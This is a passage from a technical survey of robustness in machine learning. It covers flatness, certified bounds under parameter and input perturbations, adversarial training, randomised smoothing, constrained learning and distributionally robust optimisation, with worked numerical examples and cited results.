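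Recent papers disagree about whether good predictions require flatness. Several of them study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts well on new data only much later. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that flatness is required. According to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), its evidence is that steering networks away from flat solutions significantly delayed good predictions. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) repeated this work on language and vision tasks and added modular arithmetic. Some networks became flat without predicting well, and sharp ones often predicted well. A delay shows that flatness can affect how fast a network learns, but a sharp network that eventually predicts well is a counterexample to the claim that flatness is required.

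*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise found that sharper solutions predicted better and more reliably in some networks. By contrast, Vardhan (2026) proved in *Flatness and Generalization* that the flattest exact fits of certain two-layer networks always predict well if the labels contain little noise and the network can closely approximate the true relation. Flatness is therefore a sign of good prediction under some conditions, but a modeller who uses SAM still needs test data to find out whether it helped.

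### Certificates for parameter errors

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same for every parameter error in a set. The set is often a box, in which each weight may be off by up to ε regardless of the others. A box describes rounding errors well.

The worst-case effect of weight errors in a network's last layer can be calculated exactly. This layer computes a score for each class from its input z and that class's own weights. If each weight can be off by up to ε, the errors can lower the leading score by up to ε‖z‖₁ and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε‖z‖₁. If z = (1, 2, 3) and the gap is 1.2, the prediction cannot change for any ε below 0.1.

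*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) extends this to errors in earlier layers, whose effects pass through all the later ones. As *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) explains, the resulting bound contains the product of the norms of the later layers' weights. If ten later layers each have a norm of 2, the bound on the original change grows by a factor of 1,024. The actual change grows that much only if it points in the worst direction at every layer.

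Ignoring cancellation also loosens bounds, just as treating a fitted line's slope and starting value as unrelated intervals almost doubled the range of its prediction.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) reduces this looseness by carrying linear bounds back through the whole network instead of bounding each layer separately. The sign of each weight determines whether the upper or lower bound applies. If the weight's interval includes zero, the sign is unknown and a valid bound has to cover both cases. Trained networks often have many weights near zero, so this can happen even with a small box.

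A failed certificate therefore does not show that a prediction is fragile. Showing that requires finding an allowed parameter error that changes the prediction.

### Using a fitted model as a constraint

Parameter errors can do more damage when a planner uses a fitted model as a constraint in a later decision. The plan that best meets the planner's objective while satisfying the model is often one for which the model's prediction is too favourable. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) warns that optimisation can systematically select such plans even when the model's errors are small.

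Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, measured the effect in a simplified food-aid problem for Syria. The planner wants the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs and has a palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model predicts palatability from the amounts of 25 foods. The data came from a simulator, so Maragno and colleagues could check each chosen basket's true palatability.

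One model, an ensemble of decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.006 on validation data but 0.250 on the baskets that the optimiser chose. Much of the increase came from extrapolation. When Maragno and colleagues restricted the optimiser to weighted averages of baskets in the data, the error fell to 0.017, but the average solution time rose from about half a second to a minute.

To deal with uncertain parameters, they fitted many models to random samples of the data and limited the share α that could reject the chosen basket. With α = 0, every model must predict a palatability of at least 0.5. This is a robust constraint whose uncertainty set contains only the fitted models. (Disagreement between such models can also express doubt about a single prediction.)

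Maragno and colleagues tested this with 25 decision trees and 1,000 baskets, averaging over 100 sets of costs. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0 raised the true palatability of the chosen baskets by 11.3% and their cost by 2.5%. Baskets fell below the threshold less often, and by less when they did. Predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, so the predictions overstated the improvement even with all 25 trees in agreement. Trees fitted to similar data can make the same mistake. The researchers suggest combining different types of model to guard against choosing the wrong type.

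Bertsimas and Margaritis (2023), in *Global Optimization*, instead put a norm ball around one fitted model. They replace a difficult constraint with a model fitted to sample points, such as the linear rule β₀ + β·x ≥ 0. Each weight βⱼ may be off by a proportion zⱼ, with ‖z‖ ≤ ρ. The robust counterpart is

β₀ + β·x − ρ‖(β₁x₁, …, βₙxₙ)‖∗ ≥ 0

Suppose β₀ = −4, β = (2, −1) and x = (3, 1), so the left side is 1 without the margin. If each weight can be off by 10%, the margin is 0.1 × (6 + 1) = 0.7 and x is still acceptable. At 20% the margin is 1.4, and the planner has to choose a different x. Proportional errors also leave zero weights at zero, so a decision tree that splits on one feature at a time still does. Bertsimas and Margaritis applied such sets to linear models and decision trees, but not to neural networks.

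On a collection of 77 benchmark problems, adding robustness brought the solution closer to the best possible value in 11 cases and made no difference in 26. In many others it left no solution that satisfied all the constraints. Bertsimas and Margaritis therefore solved each problem with several radii, including zero, and kept the best result. This is a sensible way to search for good solutions, but a solution found with a radius of zero has no robustness guarantee.

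Unlike the ball, the resampled models directly reflect how the parameters vary from sample to sample. Other methods use the model's measured errors. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* derives a probabilistic guarantee that the true constraint holds, and *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025) builds the uncertainty set from the model's loss.

### Protection against the choice of training data

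Retraining a model on slightly different data can change many individual predictions without changing its accuracy. In *Stable Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) give the example of a hospital sepsis warning system, where an update might suddenly trigger alerts for many patients. They minimise the total loss on the worst possible training subset of size k to make models less dependent on the split between training and validation data.

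For a given model, the worst subset consists of the k examples with the largest losses. If the clinic sets k to 350, it fits the model to whichever 350 of its 500 patients the model predicts worst. The sum of the k largest losses has the same form as the margin under a budget of uncertainty, so linear programming duality again gives an exact reformulation. This reformulation is convex if the loss is convex. For tree-based models, Bertsimas and colleagues also tried an approximation that uses 20 random subsets.

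They chose the worst subset over an average of subsets mainly because it is easier to compute. Bertsimas and Paskov (2020) had shown in *Stable Regression* that, for regression, the same approach protects against the hardest subpopulation in the data. The drawback is that a wrongly labelled patient is likely to be among the worst predicted, and so has more influence than in ordinary fitting.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on 30 datasets. For each, they drew 100 random samples of the training data, fitted a model to each sample and compared the models' predicted probabilities for the same test examples. Lower variance in these probabilities means they depend less on the choice of sample. The results here are averages over the datasets, for models tuned by cross-validation.

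| Model | Stable version | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, stable | Variance, ordinary | Variance, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | exact | 77.9% | 81.3% | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |
| Logistic regression | exact | 67.1% | 66.3% | 0.0086 | 0.0074 |
| Random forest | 20 subsets | 85.4% | 85.4% | 0.0138 | 0.0136 |
| Optimal classification tree | 20 subsets | 82.9% | 82.6% | 0.021 | 0.019 |

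The exact versions took less than half as long to fit as the ordinary models, while the sampled versions of the tree-based models took two to three times as long. Predictions became more stable for all four models, but much more so only for the support vector machine, whose typical variation fell from about 9 to 6 percentage points.

The support vector machine's gain in accuracy is less convincing than the averages suggest. When Bertsimas and colleagues ranked the ordinary version and three stable versions by accuracy on each dataset, the ordinary version had an average rank of 1.6 and the exact stable version 1.5. Large gains on a few datasets probably account for most of the difference in average accuracy. For logistic regression, the ordinary version ranked clearly higher, at 1.4 against 2.6, so the extra stability usually came with a small loss of accuracy.

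## Adversarial robustness

A neural network can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify an altered copy that a person can't distinguish from the original. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand changes deliberately chosen to cause such errors. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network that classified 94% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. It got almost none right when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

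### An opponent instead of an unknown error

Adversarial training, the usual defence, is the robust fitting problem with a norm ball around each training input:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ)) ]

The loss is the same as for linear models with uncertain inputs, but here f is a neural network and the ball of radius ε contains the altered inputs an opponent could produce. The ball around a glucose reading instead represents the clinic's uncertainty about the true level, which a better instrument would reduce. Suppose an insurer pays for laser treatment whenever a network detects damage in a retinal photograph, and a dishonest clinic alters pictures of healthy eyes until the network detects damage. The insurer's training photographs may be perfectly accurate, and more measurements would not shrink the ball, because its size depends on how much the clinic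 can alter a picture without anyone noticing.

Planning for the worst case is also more reasonable when there is an opponent. Independent errors tend to cancel, but an opponent can choose changes that reinforce each other, and can choose new ones for every photograph. A separate limit on the changes to each input is therefore suitable for modelling an attack, although it is often too conservative for noise.

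The other difference is computational, since the dual-norm formula does not work for a network. Checking exactly whether any allowed perturbation changes a prediction is NP-complete (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). Researchers therefore either search for a bad perturbation, which can underestimate the worst case, or calculate a bound, which can overestimate it.

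### Searching for a bad perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient ascent, usually called PGD. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it repeats the step

δ ← Π[ δ + η × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ) ]

where η is the step size and Π returns any entry that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, an entry at 7/255 would move to 9/255, and Π cuts it back to 8/255. After several steps, the training procedure updates θ to reduce the loss on the altered photographs.

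A network with one input and two hidden units shows how this search can fail. Let the margin be the true class's lead over its nearest rival, so the prediction is correct while the margin is positive. Suppose that shifting the input by δ gives the margin

m(δ) = 1 − 0.5 × max(0, δ) − 1.5 × max(0, −δ − 0.5)

With a radius of 1, the worst shift is δ = −1, where the margin is 0.25. An attack that starts just to the right of 0 moves right, because the margin falls in that direction, and ends at δ = 1 with a margin of 0.5. An attack that starts between −0.5 and 0 stays there because the margin is flat. Only an attack that starts to the left of −0.5 reaches the worst shift. Attackers can restart from several random points, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, too many for restarts to cover every combination.

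*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Networks trained with one method classified 51.31% of photographs correctly under 50 steps of PGD. They classified 42.43% correctly under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted test. PGD was therefore too weak to reveal the networks' vulnerability on about 9% of the photographs.

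A weak search during training can do more harm. In the same experiments, networks trained at a radius of 12/255 with a single gradient step per photograph had a clean accuracy of 80.23% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Bounding every perturbation

A failed attack says nothing about the perturbations it did not try. A guarantee requires a bound that covers all of them.

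Interval bound propagation calculates the range of each unit layer by layer. In the small network, with δ between −1 and 1, max(0, δ) is at most 1 and max(0, −δ − 0.5) is at most 0.5. Combining these gives a margin of at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the method cannot certify the prediction. The bound is too pessimistic because one unit reaches its maximum at δ = 1 and the other at δ = −1.

A convex relaxation preserves each unit's dependence on δ by replacing its bent graph with a convex region that contains it. The straight line joining the ends of each graph shows that the first unit is at most (1 + δ)/2 and the second at most (1 − δ)/4. The margin is then at least 0.375 + 0.125δ, which has a minimum of 0.25 at δ = −1. This is the exact answer here, but in deep networks relaxations usually leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum. Exact verifiers close the gap by splitting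 the problem into cases according to whether each unit is on or off, and the number of cases can double with every split.

| Method | Smallest margin at radius 1 | Prediction appears safe up to radius |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starting just right of 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| True worst case | 0.25 | about 1.17 |
| Convex relaxation | 0.25 | about 1.17 |
| Interval bounds | −0.25 | 0.875 |

At a radius of 1.5, the attack fails to find a shift that changes the prediction, although an allowed one exists. Interval bounds certify a radius within which no shift can change the prediction, but this radius is smaller than it could be.

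Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the network's units. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the leading class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no shift of ℓ₂ length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The hardest case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The input is then Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, so a shift has to be at least R long to reach it.

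The probability p has to be estimated by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. If the lower confidence limit for p is 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same class, the limit is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 0.80. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the network.

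Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If no score can change by more than K per unit of input distance, a margin of m between the top two scores cannot disappear within a distance of m/(2K).

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the prediction is correct throughout the ball. *LiST* (2026) explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The gap between these two depends heavily on how the network was trained.

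In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared adversarially trained networks with networks of the same design trained for certification. The loss for the certification-trained networks combined a bound on the worst-case loss, computed by interval propagation, with a term that rewarded giving attacked photographs the class probabilities that the adversarially trained network gave the originals.

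| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 | adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
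| TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 | certified | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, the certified network's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%. The adversarially trained network's could be almost anything up to 41.99%. The figure of about 0% means only that the verifier proved none of the first ten photographs safe within 1,000 seconds each. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, although nobody can currently prove it.

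The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its output can change. Larger networks on public leaderboards score well above 42% under attack, so the gap between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy is wider than it appears in the table.

Tighter bounds do not necessarily produce better networks. De Palma reports that the loosest relaxations worked best for training because they vary more smoothly with the parameters. Recent methods, such as that of Melis and colleagues, mix these relaxations with attacks. The mixture is not a bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes from a separate verification after training.

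Smoothing results use the ℓ₂ norm, so they are not directly comparable with ℓ∞ results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.75, and 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 is an ℓ₂ shift of about 1.74, more than twice the radius certified on that dataset. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies the limit on rates of change to networks with billions of parameters, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 is 8% higher than in earlier work.

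### Putting a limit on one of the losses

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. A common remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss L(θ) and the loss on attacked inputs A(θ), with a fixed weight. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, instead minimise the ordinary loss subject to a limit on the other:

minimise L(θ) subject to A(θ) ≤ c

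They solve this through the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

max over μ ≥ 0 of { min over θ of [ L(θ) + μ(A(θ) − c) ] }

The algorithm alternates between reducing the expression in square brackets and updating the multiplier μ. It raises μ when A(θ) exceeds c and lowers it, but never below zero, when A(θ) is below c. At the solution, μ is the rate at which the lowest achievable ordinary loss rises as c decreases. If μ = 0.5, reducing c by 0.01 raises that loss by about 0.005.

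With a fixed weight, the modeller learns the adversarial loss only after training, and has to train again with another weight if it is too high. A weighted sum can also miss good models altogether. Suppose only three models are available:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the limit is 1.3, B is the best choice. But B never has the smallest weighted sum, because its sum is smaller than A's only when the weight on the adversarial loss is above 0.43, and smaller than C's only when that weight is below 0.14.

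The Lagrangian has the same weakness, since for any given μ it is also a weighted sum. The theory avoids the problem by assuming a class of models rich enough that, for any two models, another approximately averages their outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, averaging the outputs of A and C gives an ordinary loss of at most 0.4 and an adversarial loss of at most 1.3. That model is better than B, so failing to find B does not matter. Chamon and colleagues extend the result to non-convex losses.

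They also prove that, with enough data, both losses stay close to their targets on new inputs, whereas the usual guarantee for a weighted sum covers only the total. But the proof applies to a model drawn at random from those produced during training, not necessarily to the last one. It also assumes the computer can nearly minimise the Lagrangian at every step, and it covers only the attack used in training, not the true worst case.

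In Chamon and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the weight μ rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, so no single fixed weight could have matched it throughout. The resulting network was more robust than an adversarially trained one and had higher clean accuracy, but training took two to five times as many passes through the data. Chamon and colleagues then used the constrained network as a starting point for ordinary training. This made it less robust, but it was still more robust than a network trained normally from random values. They concluded that the constraint had moved the network early in training to a region with more robust solutions.

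Robey and colleagues minimise the adversarial loss subject to a limit on the ordinary loss. They call the problem semi-infinite because it has finitely many parameters but infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation. They prove that an average over randomly drawn perturbations can replace the maximum over all perturbations, provided that those with high loss are more likely to be drawn. In practice, they draw perturbations by adding random noise to each step of gradient ascent.

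| Training on CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES, a weighted-sum method | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| Constrained, limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Constrained, limit 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Same method, fixed weight of 0.1 on ordinary loss | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Robey and colleagues credit the adaptive multiplier for the strong robust accuracy, but the last row weakens this claim. The network trained with the best fixed weight was 0.6 percentage points less accurate under attack than the constrained network with a limit of 0.8, but 1.4 points more accurate on clean photographs. Only the looser limit of 1.0 produced clearly higher robust accuracy than every fixed weight they tried. Robust accuracy was also measured with a fairly weak attack. Using a constraint still requires some tuning, since Chamon and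 colleagues chose their limits by trial and error.

### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the worst-case requirement by counting a prediction as robust if it is correct for all but a small share τ of the perturbations in the ball, measured under a chosen distribution such as the uniform one. This is a chance constraint on each input.

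The corresponding relaxed loss is the smallest number that the model's loss exceeds for at most a share τ of perturbations. This is hard to minimise, so training instead minimises the average loss over the worst share τ, known as the conditional value at risk. Suppose 95 of 100 perturbations have a loss of 0.1 and the other five have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With τ = 5%, the relaxed loss is 0.1, the conditional value at risk is 3 and the worst-case loss is 5. Training therefore accounts for the rare perturbations that the relaxed loss leaves out, but gives the very worst one less influence than minimising the worst-case loss would.

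In high dimensions, the relaxed requirement can be met with almost no loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robey and colleagues analyse two classes with normally distributed inputs and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier for the worst case is the one that would be best without perturbations if the centre of each class were closer to the boundary by ε. For the relaxed requirement, this shift is much smaller, because a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the direction that does damage. With 3,072 input dimensions and τ = 1%, the shift is about 0.04ε.

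Ignoring 1% of random perturbations removes about 96% of the margin that an opponent would force the classifier to keep, which explains both the small loss of clean accuracy and the weak protection. On CIFAR-10, the probabilistically robust network had a clean accuracy of 93.82%, almost the same as with ordinary training, but only 0.71% under attack. Zhang (2026) reports in *Optimisation Problems in Constrained Machine Learning* that overlap between classes also limits probabilistic robustness, but less severely, and that the limit rises with the share of perturbations ignored.

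### Protection against ordinary noise

A certificate covers every error inside the ball, whether caused by an opponent or a faulty camera, but it may be a poor way to deal with the camera. Suppose a linear score gives the same weight v to all 3,072 colour values, each of which can change by up to ε. An opponent can shift the score by 3,072εv. Independent random changes drawn uniformly from the same range typically shift it by only 32εv, or 1/96 as much, because they mostly cancel.

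Robey and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on uniform random noise from the same ball the attack used. In the strictest noise test, a photograph counts only if the network classifies it correctly under at least 99% of the noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Correct under at least 99% of noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
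| Ordinary, with random noise added | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Noise barely affected the adversarially trained network, but its accuracy without noise was so low that the ordinary network did better on average. Adversarial training did better only on the strictest noise test. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary training beat every adversarial method on both noise measures. Probabilistic training did best under noise on both collections, so it is the better choice here if nobody is attacking the network.

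Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, tested language models on more realistic errors, namely sentences with deleted, swapped or replaced words. They had first fine-tuned the models (trained them further for a particular task) on small sets of clean sentences. A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount, so they perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. Each number could change by up to 0.0001 in the direction that increased the loss.

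The task was to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding adversarial training. LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean text | Replaced words | Deleted words | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| All parameters | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

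With LoRA, adversarial training raised accuracy more on clean text than on noisy text, so the gap widened. It seems to have helped mainly as regularisation, improving the model overall rather than making it less sensitive to noise. In a separate test on clean questions, it helped more when there was less training data, raising LoRA's accuracy from 36.29% to 43.30% with 5% of the data but only from 91.56% to 91.77% with all of it.

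Typing errors were a harder test, because deleting one letter can make a model split a familiar word into several rare pieces whose embeddings lie far outside the norm ball. On a task of identifying how two words are related, adversarial training with the norm ball only raised accuracy from 60.67% to 60.84% when a letter was missing. Cohen and colleagues then added a second uncertainty set, made up of single-character edits, and trained on the edit that appeared most damaging. Accuracy with a missing letter rose to 65.14%, while accuracy on clean text barely changed.

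## Distributional robustness

A model can fail even when nobody alters its inputs, because the population it serves has changed. Most of the clinic's patients may be in their fifties, while a second hospital that adopts the model mainly treats people over seventy. Distributional robustness is protection against such changes. The standard way to seek it is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which puts the uncertainty in the distribution of patients instead of in each patient's data:

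min over θ of [ max over Q in A of E_Q[ loss(y, f(x, θ)) ] ]

Here Q is a probability distribution over patients, E_Q is the average under Q, and A is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the modeller wants to prepare for. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with losses in place of utilities. It reduces to ordinary training when A contains only the training distribution, and to robust optimisation when A contains every distribution over an uncertainty set.

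*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes many implausible ones, however much data the modeller has. In machine learning, researchers more often build the set from the training data, by reweighting the examples, moving them or changing the mix of known groups.

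### Reweighting the examples

Suppose five patients have losses of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10. The average loss is 3.2, but the worst 40% of patients, with losses of 10 and 2, average 6. The 6 is the conditional value at risk, taken here over patients instead of over perturbations of one input. It is also the largest average loss over an ambiguity set containing every reweighting that gives no patient more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the usual weight of 20%. The worst reweighting therefore puts half the weight on the loss of 10 and half on a loss of 2.

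Training on the average loss of the worst 40% concentrates on the patients the model predicts worst. Reducing both losses of 1 to 0 would lower the overall average to 2.8 but leave the worst-40% average at 6. Reducing the 10 to 8 would also lower the overall average to 2.8, and would lower the worst-40% average to 5. A worst-40% average of 6 also guarantees that no group containing at least 40% of the training patients has an average loss above 6, even if nobody has named that group.

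However, a wrongly labelled patient can gain too much influence, as with the worst training subsets in *Stable Classification*. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators from robust statistics instead use the most favourable distribution in a set. If no patient may have more than 1.25 times the usual weight, the most favourable reweighting drops the 10 and gives an average of 1.5.

A divergence ball limits the overall change in the weights instead of capping each one. If patient i's weight is rᵢ times the usual weight, the χ² (chi-squared) ball of radius ρ contains the weights with

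(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

Total variation measures the share of probability that moves from some patients to others.

| Allowed reweightings | Worst weights on losses 1, 1, 2, 2, 10 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 3.2 |
| χ² ball, ρ = 0.04 | 17%, 17%, 19%, 19%, 28% | 3.89 |
| Total variation up to 0.2 | 0%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 5 |
| At most 2.5 times the usual weight | 0%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 6 |
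| Any weights | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 10 |

### Small balls and the variance of the loss

Under the χ² ball, the worst case has a simple form. Let ℓ̄ be the average loss and s the standard deviation of the losses. The new weights change the average by

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − 1)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) ≤ √ρ × s

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and subtracting ℓ̄ makes no difference because the rᵢ average 1. The worst-case loss is therefore at most ℓ̄ + √ρ s. It equals this bound when each rᵢ − 1 is proportional to ℓᵢ − ℓ̄, which is possible as long as this makes no weight negative. In the example, s is about 3.43, so a radius of 0.04 gives 3.2 + 0.2 × 3.43 ≈ 3.89.

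Kuhn and colleagues show that, after rescaling, nearly the same formula holds for other smooth divergences when the radius is small and the losses are bounded. Total variation is not smooth, and its margin depends instead on the largest and smallest losses. In the table, this margin is 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8.

Researchers call this effect variance regularisation, although the added term is a standard deviation. Adding the term directly to the training loss generally makes the problem non-convex, and the total can fall even when the model gets worse. With a coefficient of 2, for example, raising both losses of 1 to 2 would lower ℓ̄ + 2s from 10.06 to 10, because the losses become more alike. DRO avoids both problems because its weights are never negative. Raising a patient's loss therefore can't lower the worst-case loss, and if the loss is convex in θ, the worst-case loss is too.

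### Moving the examples

Reweighting the training examples cannot represent a patient unlike any of them. If the second hospital treats people older than anyone in the training data, or its instrument reads higher, the values in the examples have to change.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to the cost of reshaping one pile of sand into another. For a number p ≥ 1, it is

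W_p = min over transport plans of ( E[ distanceᵖ ] )^(1/p)

where a transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each point to each other point. With p = 1 this is the average distance moved. Longer moves count for more as p grows, and in the limit, W_∞, only the longest move matters. If one of five glucose readings is wrong by 1.5 and the rest are correct, the average distance is 0.3 and the largest is 1.5. If all five are wrong by 0.3, both distances are 0.3.

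Adversarial training is distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with the Wasserstein distance W_∞, which measures the largest distance that any probability moves. If labels cannot change, each patient's input can move by at most δ within a W_∞ ball of radius δ around the training data. A distribution in the ball may split one patient's probability between several new inputs, but the average loss over those inputs cannot exceed the loss at the worst of them. The worst-case expected loss is therefore the adversarial training loss with radius δ.

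The average distance never exceeds the largest, so a W₁ ball of radius δ contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius, along with other distributions. In the earlier hinge-loss example, moving each of three patients by up to 0.3 raised the total loss from 2.5 to 3.1. If only the average is limited to 0.3, the misclassified patient can move by 0.9 while the others stay fixed, and the total reaches 3.4.

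### When moving the data becomes a norm penalty

If the loss changes by at most K per unit of a linear model's score, moving an input by a distance d raises the loss by at most Kd‖β‖∗. Limiting the average distance to δ therefore limits the worst-case loss to

(1/n) Σ lossᵢ + δK‖β‖∗

which is the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn showed in 2018 that many DRO problems over Wasserstein balls can be rewritten exactly as finite convex problems. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, give conditions under which the result is exactly the penalised loss above:

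- The model is linear, and the loss is a convex function of the residual or, in classification, of the signed score.
- The slope of the loss has a finite limit K, as it does for the absolute, Huber, hinge and logistic losses.
- The inputs can take any value.
- The labels cannot change.

The survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives the same equality for any convex loss with a limited slope when the data can lie anywhere in the space.

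These conditions do not require the data to be non-separable, as the earlier support vector machine result did. A distribution can split one patient's probability, but an ordinary uncertainty set cannot. For example, suppose the data contain a single patient with a signed score of 3, and that ‖β‖∗ = 1 and δ = 0.3. Moving the whole patient by 0.3 lowers the score to 2.7, where the hinge loss is still zero. Moving only 1% of the patient's probability by 30 units lowers the score for that share to −27, which gives an expected loss of 0.28. Moving smaller shares further brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 0.3, the value of the penalty.

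The same example shows that the worst case can be unrealistic, since no glucose reading is wrong by 30 units in this direction. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that such measurements cannot be negative. If the modeller restricts the inputs to a plausible range, the penalty generally gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For piecewise linear losses, such as the hinge loss, the exact problem is still a finite convex problem, so a modeller who knows the range can solve it instead.

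They also find it hard to justify fixing the labels, because few real labels are exact. In their more general version, flipping a label counts as moving a distance κ. A flip raises the logistic loss by the signed score m, so when m/κ exceeds ‖β‖∗, flipping the label raises the loss more per unit of distance than moving the input does.

The slope of squared loss is unbounded, so the worst-case loss over a W₁ ball is infinite unless β is zero. Moving a share γ of one patient's probability by a distance proportional to 1/γ adds a loss that grows like 1/γ as γ shrinks. Limiting the root-mean-square distance, W₂, keeps the worst case finite, and the worst shift then moves each input in proportion to its residual.

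| Distance limited to δ | Loss of a linear model | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | squared | (1/n) Σ (\|rᵢ\| + δ‖β‖∗)² |
| Root mean square | squared | (√((1/n) Σ rᵢ²) + δ‖β‖∗)² |
| Average | squared | infinite unless β = 0 |
| Average | slope at most K | (1/n) Σ lossᵢ + δK‖β‖∗ |

For a neural network, the largest slope of the loss with respect to the input replaces K‖β‖∗, and the formula is in general only an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing this slope is NP-hard for some convex functions.

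### Why reweighting can return the ordinary classifier

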